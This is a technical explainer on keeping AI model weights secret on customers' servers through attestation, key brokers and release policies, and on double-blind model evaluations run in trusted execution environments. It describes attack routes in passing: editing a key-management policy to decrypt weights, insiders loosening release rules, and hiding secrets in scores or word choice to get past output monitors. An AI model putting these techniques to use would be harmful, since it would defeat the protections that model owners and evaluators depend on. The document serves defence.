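Fixing a bug in the inference server changes its hash, so the laboratory needs a rule for accepting new versions. The strictest rule is to accept only measurements on a fixed list. That list can grow quickly, because changing any measured component gives a new value. On AMD's chips, the launch digest also depends on the number of virtual processors. If the laboratory supports three versions of the virtual firmware, four versions of its own image and five VM sizes, it needs 60 reference values.

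The other common rule accepts anything that the publisher has signed. The laboratory then has to list only one public key, but it approves every future release without seeing it. In March 2026, attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into official releases of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026) reported that two more infected versions appeared three days later on the container image site Docker Hub. A rule that trusted Aqua Security's official releases would have accepted the infected official releases.

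Some publishers add a signed record of which source and build system produced a package, but that record can be accurate even when the package is malware. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) mentions a self-spreading attack on npm, a collection of JavaScript packages, in which the malicious packages had valid records of origin.

A rule based on signatures also needs a minimum version number, to stop the customer from rolling back to an old release with a known flaw. But newer versions aren't always safer. Edgeless Systems fixed the logging flaw in Contrast in version 1.8.1, but the developers hadn't copied the fix to the main branch, so the flaw returned in version 1.9.0 and remained until version 1.12.2. A laboratory that required version 1.8.1 or later would have accepted all of these faulty releases.

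Exact hashes avoid this problem if the laboratory removes the hashes of faulty versions from its list. For a routine update, it can add the new hash, wait for the customer to restart the server, and then remove the old one. If the update fixes a leak, the laboratory should remove the old hash first, even though the customer then can't restart the model until he has installed the new version. The laboratory should also keep the list on its own machines. If the list were on the customer's disk, he could restore an old copy that still contained the faulty version's hash.

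Removing a reference value affects only later checks. A server that already has the key can keep running the old version until something stops it.

Exact hashes suit the laboratory because it builds the software itself and can generate the whole list automatically. A company that uses many outside programs may find it impractical to list every hash, and may instead accept software signed by one of a few publishers if it meets a minimum version and is not on a list of forbidden releases.

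### Certifying a property instead of a hash

Property-based attestation separates judging the code from comparing hashes. A trusted evaluator certifies that software with a particular hash has a particular property, and the relying party asks only for the property.

1. The laboratory gives an evaluator the source of its inference program and the means to build it.
2. The evaluator checks that the program doesn't store or send out the customer's records.
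3. The evaluator signs a certificate with the program's measurement, the property, the conditions under which it holds and an expiry date.
4. The server produces an ordinary attestation report.
5. A verifier confirms that the measurement in the report matches a valid certificate, and informs the customer that the program has the property.

The customer doesn't need to see the source or keep a list of hashes. Each new version the laboratory releases gets a new certificate, so the customer's rule stays the same. The customer doesn't need to know which version is running, either. The verifier can withhold the measurement, or the server can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows the measurement is on the certified list without revealing which one it is.

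Evaluating the code is the hard part. An evaluator can easily confirm that debugging is off, but to confirm that the code never leaks the weights, they would have to account for every request that any user might send. Nobody can test all of those, and a formal proof for a complete inference server with its GPU libraries would be an enormous task. More realistically, an evaluator would certify narrower properties, such as that the program has no remote shell, writes to no disk, and logs only certain fields.

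The certificate must also cover the unmeasured inputs. A program that keeps no logs at one setting may record everything at another, so the evaluator has to fix the settings or show that the program ignores them. If someone later finds a bug, the evaluator must withdraw the certificate, and the verifier must check for withdrawals each time it checks a server.

This arrangement would help the customer more than the laboratory. The laboratory can read its own code and compare hashes directly, so an evaluator would add another party that could make a mistake. Without one, the customer would have to take the laboratory's word, whereas an evaluator he chose would give him an independent opinion.

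## How are the weights released once the check has passed?

The laboratory has approved a measurement and can recognise a server that runs its software. It now needs a service that checks the customer's server each time it starts, and hands over the key to the weights only if every check succeeds.

### Why the weights travel first

The laboratory encrypts its 500 GB of weights with a random 32-byte key and sends the encrypted file by any convenient route, such as a download or a box of disks. The customer can back up this file, and the laboratory withholds only the key until the server passes attestation. When the server restarts, it reads the encrypted weights from its own disk, which avoids another 400 seconds of copying, and requests the key again.

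The encrypted weights can take several forms. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) recommends an encrypted container image, because companies already use such images to distribute software. Confidential AI sends an encrypted disk volume to the customer's storage. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows either encrypted files inside the workload's image or separate encrypted storage.

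Storing the weights outside the measured image is more convenient for the laboratory, because otherwise every new model would change the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise recommend a generic loader, a program that can decrypt and run many different models. The loader can't contain the decryption key, because the customer has the image and could extract any secret in it.

The laboratory should use authenticated encryption, which lets the loader detect a changed block, because encryption alone doesn't stop the customer from altering the file. It should also sign a description of the whole file, so that the loader can reject blocks in the wrong order and an old version of the model.

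Large systems often encrypt the key as well, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored on the customer's disk beside the weights. The wrapping key stays in a key management system (KMS), which uses keys on request without revealing them. The laboratory can use one wrapping key for many models.

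### One release from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory runs a key broker, a service that decides whether to release a key, on its own machine. The steps below follow the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a nonce and GPU evidence added.

1. Key pair. The loader in the confidential VM generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the VM's memory.
2. Challenge. The VM opens a TLS connection to the broker and asks for a nonce. The broker sends one and records the time.
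3. Evidence. The VM collects the GPUs' evidence and hashes it together with the nonce and its own public key. It puts the hash in the report data and requests a signed report.
4. Request. The VM sends the broker the report, the certificates, the public key, the GPU evidence and the wrapped data key.
5. Appraisal. The verifier checks the signatures and recomputes the hash in the report data. It gives the broker a list of facts, such as the launch measurement, the firmware versions and whether debugging is off.
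6. Decision. The broker compares these facts with its policy for this model.
7. Release. The broker marks the nonce as used and asks the KMS to unwrap the data key. It encrypts the data key to the VM's public key, sends it and logs the decision.
8. Decryption. The VM recovers the data key and deletes the private key it used. It then reads the weights from disk block by block, decrypts them in protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over their encrypted sessions.

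Keeping the appraisal separate from the decision lets the laboratory apply different rules to the same facts. It might release a small, cheap model to a server with slightly old firmware but withhold its best model.

In step 7 the broker briefly holds the unencrypted data key in memory. The laboratory therefore has to protect the broker as carefully as the weights, unless the KMS can itself encrypt the data key to the VM's public key.

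### When someone relays the connection

Encrypting the data key to a public key in the report protects it even if the TLS connection ends at the wrong machine. We can illustrate this with the small numbers from earlier, leaving out the GPU evidence. Public keys are remainders after division by 23, with g = 5, and the toy hash is the remainder after division by 97.

The VM picks the private key 9, which gives the public key 11, the remainder of 5^9. The broker's nonce is 33. The nonce followed by the public key is 3311, which leaves a remainder of 13, so the VM puts 13 in its report. The customer's ordinary server, between the VM and the broker, passes everything on unchanged. The broker also computes 13, so it accepts.

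Suppose the data key is 41. The broker picks a secret number, 3, for this one message. It computes 5^3, which leaves 10, and 11^3, which leaves 20. It adds 20 to the data key and sends 10 and 61. The VM computes 10^9, which also leaves 20, and subtracts that from 61 to get 41. The ordinary server has seen 11, 10 and 61, but it needs one of the two secret numbers to work out the 20. (A real system would derive an encryption key from the shared secret instead of adding it.)

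The ordinary server could try to substitute its own public key. If its private key is 2, its public key is also 2, and 3302 leaves a remainder of 4. The broker refuses because the report contains 13 instead of 4.

This protection holds only if nothing but the approved software in the TEE ever has the private key. The loader must generate the key there from good random numbers, never export it, and never put anyone else's public key in a report. RA-TLS depends on a similar condition, but a thief has much less time to steal a key that exists for a few seconds than one that a server uses for months. Deleting the private key also matters, because the ordinary server can save the encrypted data key and decrypt it if the private key leaks later.

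The VM also needs a way to verify that the weights came from the laboratory, since anyone can encrypt a message to the VM's public key. An outsider who controlled the connection and the disk could supply a different model with a matching data key, and the customer's records would then go into that model. To prevent this, the laboratory can put its public signing key in the measured image and have the loader check the laboratory's signature on the weights.

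The laboratory can still check an exporter value, so that a thief who has learned the VM's private key would also have to defeat the TLS binding.

### A sample policy

The laboratory's policy for the customer's server might look like this. C1 and C2 stand for the identifiers of the processors the laboratory has agreed to, and M8 and M9 for the launch measurements of two approved releases. The firmware numbers are invented.

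```
key:              weights-7
enabled:          yes, until 31 March 2027
signature:        chain to the stored AMD root, nothing revoked
chip:             C1 or C2
debugging:        off
migration agent:  not allowed
firmware:         version 27 or later (current, committed, at launch)
measurement:      M8 or M9
GPUs:             8, all attested, confidential mode on, debugging off
nonce:            issued under 60 seconds ago, never used before
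report data:      matches nonce, public key and GPU evidence
otherwise:        refuse, and log the reason
```

On Monday, the customer restarts the server after replacing a disk. The VM starts from the approved image and meets every condition, so the broker releases the key.

Suppose an administrator wants to find out why answers are slow, so he adds a remote login to the image and restarts the VM. The chip is genuine and its signature is valid, but the measurement is not on the list, so the broker refuses. The administrator meant no harm, but anybody who used his login could have read the weights. He can get the model running again by restoring the approved image.

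On Wednesday, the server runs the approved image again, and its current firmware is version 27. But the customer has installed that version only provisionally and can still return to version 24, which has a known flaw. The broker refuses the release because the committed version is still 24.

| Condition | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and chip | Valid, C1 | Valid, C1 | Valid, C1 |
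| Measurement | M8 | Not on the list | M8 |
| Current firmware | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Committed firmware | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| All other conditions | Met | Met | Met |
| Decision | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

A policy that looked only at the measurement would have released the key on Wednesday.

The laboratory should test refusals like these before it trusts the broker with a real key, since a broker that released keys to everybody would also pass Monday's test. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists suitable cases, including an unapproved image, a changed number of virtual processors, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificates or reference data. The accepted case uses a test key, so a mistake at this stage does no harm.

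### Key brokers in use

#### Confidential Containers

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers on many machines. Its control plane, the software that manages those machines, normally gives each group of containers an identity, and a key broker uses that identity to decide which secrets to release. Confidential AI points out that a malicious control plane could assign a false identity to get somebody else's secrets. In the laboratory's case, the customer would run the control plane.

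The Confidential Containers project replaces this trust with attestation. As NVIDIA describes it, an agent in the VM exchanges its evidence for a token and uses the token to request a particular secret. The broker fetches the secret from its KMS and delivers it to the Confidential Data Hub, a program in the VM that gives it to the AI container.

The token should include the VM's public key, and the broker should encrypt the secret to that key. Otherwise, anyone who intercepted the token could use it to get the secret. The container receives the secret unencrypted, so the laboratory's container policy has to cover the container too.

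#### AWS KMS

Amazon builds the attestation check into its key service, AWS KMS. A model owner who uses Nitro Enclaves can write a rule that allows decryption only for an enclave with a certain measurement:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "hash of the approved image"
  }
}
```

The enclave sends its attestation document with the request. AWS KMS checks the document and compares PCR0, the hash of the enclave's image, with the value in the rule. It encrypts its response to the public key in the document, so the machine that hosts the enclave can pass it on but can't read it. The model owner doesn't have to write a verifier or run a broker.

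This is convenient for a model that runs at Amazon, but these conditions apply to Amazon's own attestation documents. For an AMD server in the customer's building, the laboratory would have to put a broker in front of AWS KMS. AWS KMS would decrypt whatever the broker requested, so the security would depend on the broker.

#### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for almost exactly the laboratory's situation, a proprietary model on a customer's premises. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The platform operator sets up the firmware, the host's software and the GPUs, then launches the image. The release works much like the one above, with a fresh nonce and combined evidence from the CPU and GPU.

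NVIDIA doesn't require a particular key manager. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version in which one product from the company Fortanix handles attestation and policy, and another stores and releases the keys.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example with two AMD processors and eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. The image has no root shell and no SSH, the usual program for remote login. The model provider must register the image's hash before the broker releases a production key. The VM may connect out only to the broker, the image store and NVIDIA's source of verification data. This profile gives each VM only one GPU with 96 GB of memory, so the laboratory's 500 GB model would need a different configuration.

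#### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. The model owner signs a set of conditions, and a broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that meets them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the machine's evidence covers a single-use challenge, a measurement of the running program and a second key for receiving the decryption key. If other companies adopt the standard, a laboratory could avoid writing its conditions in a different format for each customer's broker.

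OPAQUE supplied a preview of the specification, a Python toolkit and 91 public tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The tests exercise the protocol's logic with certificate roots made up for testing, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The tests and the demonstration can therefore succeed on a laptop that has no TEE.

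OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. It reports that two independent builds of the toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds make it harder to hide a back door in the published toolkit, but they don't test the hardware checks. The runs on real machines are better evidence that those checks work, though the company itself reported the results. A laboratory that adopted the standard would have to repeat the runs on the customer's server.

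Help Net Security also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip.

### Where to keep the wrapping key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS.

| Place | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account with the cloud provider that runs the model | Easy to set up, and may support enclave conditions already | Someone who takes over the account or the provider can change the rules |
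| The model owner's own machine | The cloud provider's administrators can't edit the policy | The owner must secure the network link and build a sound KMS and verifier |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | The KMS is hard to build, and the key may vanish when the TEE stops |

The laboratory's own machine is the natural choice here, because the laboratory already needs a verifier for the customer's hardware and doesn't want the customer or a cloud provider to control the key.

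Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS disconnected until somebody needs it, at least for especially risky models. If the customer's server restarts once a month and each release takes ten minutes, the KMS is reachable for about 0.02% of the month. An attacker who has broken into the laboratory's network then has very few chances to request a key. But a server that crashes at night stays down until an employee connects the KMS.

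RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets stricter conditions for the most dangerous models. It defines five security levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what the report requires of confidential computing at these levels:

- The TEE has protection against physical attacks.
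- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored confidentially inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

The laboratory's plan meets only RAND's condition about code. The wrapping key is on an ordinary machine, and NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't cover physical attacks. So the plan may suit a commercially valuable model, but it doesn't meet RAND's conditions for a model whose theft could help a state build weapons.

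Meeting the condition about the key would change the procedure, because a key that a VM generates and keeps only in its memory disappears when the VM stops, leaving the encrypted copy on the disk useless. After each restart, the laboratory would have to send all 500 GB again through an attested connection. The 400 seconds this takes is bearable, but the laboratory would also need to keep another copy of the weights to send, and protect it equally well.

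RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for a lower security level, intended to protect against organised criminals and insiders. RAND's researchers think an organisation could introduce them within six to 12 months.

### Restarts, expiry and revocation

The VM loses the data key whenever it stops, so it has to request the key from the broker again at every restart. The laboratory can refuse each time. The customer also can't restart the model while the broker is down. In that case, NVIDIA expects the workload to stay off and show an error that identifies the cause.

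The VM could avoid this dependence by saving the data key on disk, encrypted with a key that only the same software on the same chip can derive. AMD's firmware can supply such a key. But the server could then restart even after the laboratory has withdrawn its approval, so the laboratory shouldn't allow this for a model it may need to stop.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the platform operator replace the VM in an emergency to restore service quickly, but this doesn't give the operator access to the keys. If the operator changes a measured component, the broker stops releasing production keys until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

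The laboratory can withdraw access by removing a measurement that turns out to have a flaw, removing a chip that the customer has sold, or disabling the model's key for everyone. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says that an emergency stop needs a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. Without these, an employee who discovers a leak at the weekend might not know whether he is allowed to shut down a customer's service.

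None of these measures stops a VM that already has the data key, because the broker can't remove the key from the VM's memory. This limit also applies to OPAQUE's standard, which Help Net Security says lets a model owner withdraw access later. It applies to the expiry date in the sample policy too, so a server that got the key on 30 March 2027 could still be running the model in June.

The laboratory can get closer to real expiry with a lease. The approved software requests permission from the broker to continue, and deletes the key and the weights if it doesn't get an answer in time. If the VM renews its permission every hour and each permission lasts 24 hours, the server can run for almost another day after the laboratory revokes access. A one-hour lease would stop it sooner, but even a short failure at the broker could shut down the customer's service.

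The lease needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. The host can also pause the VM, so the software should ask for permission again whenever the VM resumes. The lease works only while the VM runs the approved software as intended. It can stop an honest customer whose contract has ended, but an attacker who has taken control of the VM can skip the deletion.

Changing keys after a data key leaks doesn't protect the weights either. If the laboratory replaces the wrapping key, it has to re-encrypt only the 32-byte data key, but a thief who already has the data key doesn't need the wrapping key. If it replaces the data key, it has to encrypt and send all 500 GB again, and the old data key still opens the old file. The customer may have kept a copy of that file, so the laboratory has to treat that version of the weights as stolen.

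### Who can change the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that, with a KMS, a person needs permission under the policy to decrypt the weights but no longer needs to know the key. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore give themselves that permission.

They describe how this could happen at Amazon. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account and finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them. He edits the key's policy to allow his own account to decrypt, and decrypts the weights. He doesn't have to attack a TEE or forge a report, and the condition on PCR0 doesn't stop him because he has added a rule without it.

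Several other jobs carry the same power:

| Person | What he could do |
|---|---|
| Editor of the release policy | Remove a condition, or add one that his own server meets |
| Editor of the reference values | Approve the measurement of a program that copies the weights |
| Administrator of the verifier | Add a root key of his own, then sign any report he likes |
| Administrator of the KMS | Ask it to unwrap the data key without going through the broker |
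| Developer of the broker | Install a version that releases the key without checking |

NVIDIA acknowledges that its architecture doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. It assigns the reference values, the verifier's policy and the KMS configuration to a "key-release authority", which by default has no control over the host or the VM.

The laboratory should check who fills that role. In the flow NVIDIA describes, the model provider uploads its keys and policy to a KMS on the customer's premises. NVIDIA says that in the version for containers, the platform operator and the software supplier share control of the broker's configuration. A customer who is also the platform operator may be able to loosen the policy that is supposed to keep the weights from him. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture promises the model provider "exclusive control"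 of the weights, but the laboratory has that only if the customer can't administer the broker or the KMS.

The advantage of a broker on the customer's premises is that the model can restart without an internet connection. Like a verifier located there, the broker would need to run in a TEE that the laboratory has checked. Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential VM. The broker should also accept only policies signed with a key that stays at the laboratory, and it needs protection against a customer who restores an old policy from a backup.

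The simplest safeguard within the laboratory is to require two people to approve any change to the policy, the reference values or the broker's code. NVIDIA recommends logging each decision with the VM's identity, the measurement, the policy version, the time and the reason for any failure. The log should go to a system that the policy's editors can't alter. The laboratory may learn from the log who stole the weights, but only after the theft.

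An insider might ignore the policy and take the unencrypted weights instead. Unless the laboratory trained the model inside a TEE, these existed on its own machines before it encrypted them for the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the unencrypted copy for models that need the highest protection. The laboratory would then need a very reliable backup of the key, because it could not recover the model without it.

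## What if the receiving side has secrets too, as an outside evaluator does?

Before selling its model, the laboratory may want an outside evaluator to test whether the model helps people make weapons or break into computers. The evaluator also has a secret, its test questions. If the laboratory saw them, it could train the model to answer them well, or they could get into the training data by accident. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the model answers questions it hasn't seen.

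Without a TEE, one side has to expose its secret. Either the evaluator sends its questions to the laboratory's servers, where the laboratory can read them, or the laboratory sends the weights to the evaluator, which can keep a copy. Contracts and promises not to log anything help, but in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) doubt that these measures can prevent accidents. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. They also know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

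### One TEE that both sides have approved

Both sides can instead send their secrets to one confidential VM. Trask, Messing and colleagues compare this to a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both millionaires inspect a program that compares two numbers, outputs only who has more, and shuts down. Once an attestation report shows that a TEE is running this program, each can safely send their balance to it.

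For a model and a set of questions, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Approval. The two parties agree on an image that contains the inference program, the rules for what may leave the VM, and a public signing key for each party. Each works out the expected measurement.
2. Launch. One of them starts the image on a suitable server.
3. Two checks. The laboratory connects, sends a nonce and checks a report tied to its connection. The evaluator does the same with its own connection and nonce, so neither relies on the other's verdict.
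4. Upload. The laboratory sends the weights or their key. The evaluator sends its questions and the code that grades the answers. Each signs its upload.
5. Consent. The VM shows each party the hash of the other's upload, and any code the other has agreed to reveal. It starts only when both have approved.
6. Result. The VM runs the test, sends out the agreed result and shuts down.

The signing keys stop the host from posing as the evaluator and uploading its own grading code to a VM that holds the real weights. The measurement wouldn't reveal the impersonation, because the measured software would still be what both sides approved.

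### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation and encrypt their upload to its public key. The enclave then runs the auditor's code against the model in a sandbox, which keeps that code from interfering with the rest of the enclave's software. The enclave publishes one combined result and an attestation in a transparency log.

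Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model had to run on CPU cores, with its weights rounded to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
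|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, 16-bit weights, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine and left half the cores unused. Switching from GPU to CPU made a far bigger difference. Schnabl and colleagues say that their enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure matches the cost of using four cores without an enclave. Based on their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 500 summaries of 38 tokens, the median length, would take nearly three hours. They expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times,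 and later measurements of confidential mode on GPUs suggest that this was too pessimistic.

### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

A smaller trial in 2024 had already used a GPU. The non-profit OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used a real secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the CAMEL-bio dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

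Each organisation offered a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks and submitted it through PySyft, OpenMined's software for proposing and approving such computations. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. A confidential VM on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, then received the two real assets, ran the code and returned the result to the researcher.

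The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Reaching agreement would probably take much longer in a real evaluation, since nobody on this call had anything at stake. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

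### Trials in 2026

In August 2026, Google announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used questions that MLCommons had held back from its AILuminate safety benchmark and that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The 2024 pilot, by contrast, had used only public assets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

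The Gemini model ran in a confidential VM on Google Cloud, with Intel TDX and one H100. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and had its staff judge them. Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

AVERI has to trust Google in several ways to accept Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the inference code, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the VM's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report, and Google runs the cloud. Trask and colleagues disclose the problems with the code, the builds and the verifier, and say that AVERI knowingly accepted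 the uninspected code.

An evaluator that feared deliberate cheating by Google would gain little from this arrangement. It gives better protection against accidents, such as an employee training a model on a log without realising it contains test questions. To protect against the developer, the evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud and check the chip maker's signature with its own verifier.

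Flash Lite fits on one GPU. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) wrote for the company Tinfoil, describes a larger test on eight H200 GPUs. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the test on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The evaluator's software recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering.

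Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use but by 33.4% with the recording software attached. The recording software can't run inside a CUDA graph, which normally avoids most of the delay from sending commands to the GPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the graphs off only for the layers that the evaluator wants to record. Even without this fix, a third more computing time would be a small drawback for a test that the laboratory might otherwise refuse.

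More trials may follow. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. It plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### When two TEEs have to check each other

In the trials above, two organisations check one TEE. Red Hat calls this mutual attestation, but the term more often means that two TEEs check each other. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) defines it in this second sense, with each TEE as both attester and verifier.

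The laboratory and the evaluator would need to check each other if each kept its secret in a separate TEE. Suppose the evaluator grades answers with a secret model and wants to record the activations of the laboratory's model. The evaluator's TEE has to check the laboratory's before sending it any questions, and the laboratory's TEE has to check the evaluator's before sending back activations that nobody outside the TEEs should see. If the laboratory's TEE returned only ordinary answers that the evaluator was allowed to read, only the evaluator's TEE would need to check the other.

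Each TEE needs the other's expected measurement, and the obvious way to supply it fails. If the laboratory's image contains the hash of the evaluator's image, and the other way round, then writing in the first hash changes the second, which changes the first again. Imamura describes several ways around this:

- A trusted third party can distribute the measurements after both images are finished.
- The measurements can go in a field of the report that the launch measurement doesn't cover. On AMD's chips, for example, HOST_DATA could contain the hash of a list with both measurements, and each TEE would check the other's field as well as its measurement.
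- Both TEEs can run the same image, with a setting that decides which role each plays. Each then expects the other's measurement to equal its own, but both images have to contain the software for both roles.

Imamura's own method lets each program reconstruct the other's source code from data built into itself, much as some programs can print their own source. The program then builds the other program's image and computes its measurement. In a test with two Nitro Enclaves, this took about 100 times as long as just hashing the source. The method could be useful in a network with no central authority, but the laboratory and the evaluator already have to agree on both images, so they can sign a list instead.

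### What the agreed result can give away

Attestation shows that the approved code produced the result, but the result can still contain a secret. The evaluator's grading code has access to the model, so if it is allowed to return any text, it can return part of the weights. Likewise, the laboratory's inference code can copy the evaluator's questions into any output the laboratory receives.

The size of the result limits how much it can carry. A score between 0 and 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry about 9 bits. The laboratory's 500 GB of weights contain 4 trillion bits, so stealing them through such scores would take more than 400 billion runs. The questions are much easier to steal. If they take up 50 kB, or 400,000 bits, stealing all of them would take about 45,000 runs. If the laboratory received the full answers, one run would be enough, because the model could repeat each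 question in its answer.

Even a grading program that works as intended can leak information about the questions. The laboratory could submit a model that answers "A" to every question, and the score would reveal how many correct answers are A. It could then submit a version that gives a wrong answer whenever a question mentions anthrax, and see how far the score falls. The evaluator can prevent this by having the laboratory commit to the hash of one model in advance and by limiting the number of runs.

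Activations are riskier for the laboratory than scores. Suppose a tiny part of the model multiplies each of two inputs by a secret weight and adds the results. An evaluator who sees that inputs 1 and 2 give 8, and that inputs 2 and 1 give 7, can work out that the weights are 2 and 3. Real layers have far more weights and other operations in between, but the same algebra works on a simple layer if the evaluator can record enough inputs and outputs. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what the evaluator exports.

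#### Code that one side wants to hide

The simplest protection is to let both sides read all the code, but the inference program may contain trade secrets, and the grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code and show the other side the rest. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes functions such as adding two arrays of numbers, but none that can open a network connection.

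This blocks direct transmission, but a hidden line of code can still leak information through the result, for example by changing the last digits of an average score to spell out part of a question. The two sides therefore also need limits on the output, and code that both have read should enforce them. That code could round the score, fix the length and format of the result, and send it only after the test has finished, so that the timing carries no message.

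When the result has to be text, a simple format isn't enough to protect secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts two more language models in the path of the output, a monitor and a paraphraser. Paraphrasing can destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, but the monitor still has to catch secrets in the text's meaning, and it can make mistakes.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses a second layer of isolation for parties who share a VM but distrust each other. Such isolation can keep one side's program from reading the other's memory directly. The separation can't be complete in a test that records activations, because the evaluator's code needs access to the model's internal state.

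### What the precautions cost the evaluator

Each precaution makes the evaluation less flexible. If both sides must approve the code in advance, the evaluator can't follow up on a surprising answer with a new kind of test until the laboratory has reviewed the test's code. That review also gives the laboratory hints about the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time.

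Limiting the output to a score can hide faults in the test. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% with unreadable answers excluded. An evaluator who saw only the first number couldn't tell whether the model lacked knowledge or had failed to answer in the required format. The code can report the number of unreadable answers separately, but only if someone thinks to include that count before the code is approved.

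A reasonable compromise is to send the full answers to the evaluator and only a rounded score to the laboratory. The evaluator could already get answers through the laboratory's ordinary service, so sending them adds little risk to the weights, provided the evaluator's code never accesses the model directly. AVERI's staff read the answers in the Google trial. For tests that need activations, the evaluator may have to accept summaries or do its analysis inside the TEE with code the laboratory has checked.

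### What a signed result lets a regulator conclude

A regulator who wasn't present can check a signed result later if the report data covers the weights, the test and the score together. Suppose that, with the toy hash from before, the weights hash to 23, the test hashes to 41, and the score is 62. Joining 23 and 41 gives 2341, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 97. Joining 13 and 62 gives 1362, which leaves 4, so the report contains 04. If the laboratory claims a score of 90, the regulator calculates the remainder of 1390, gets 32 instead of 04, and rejects the claim.

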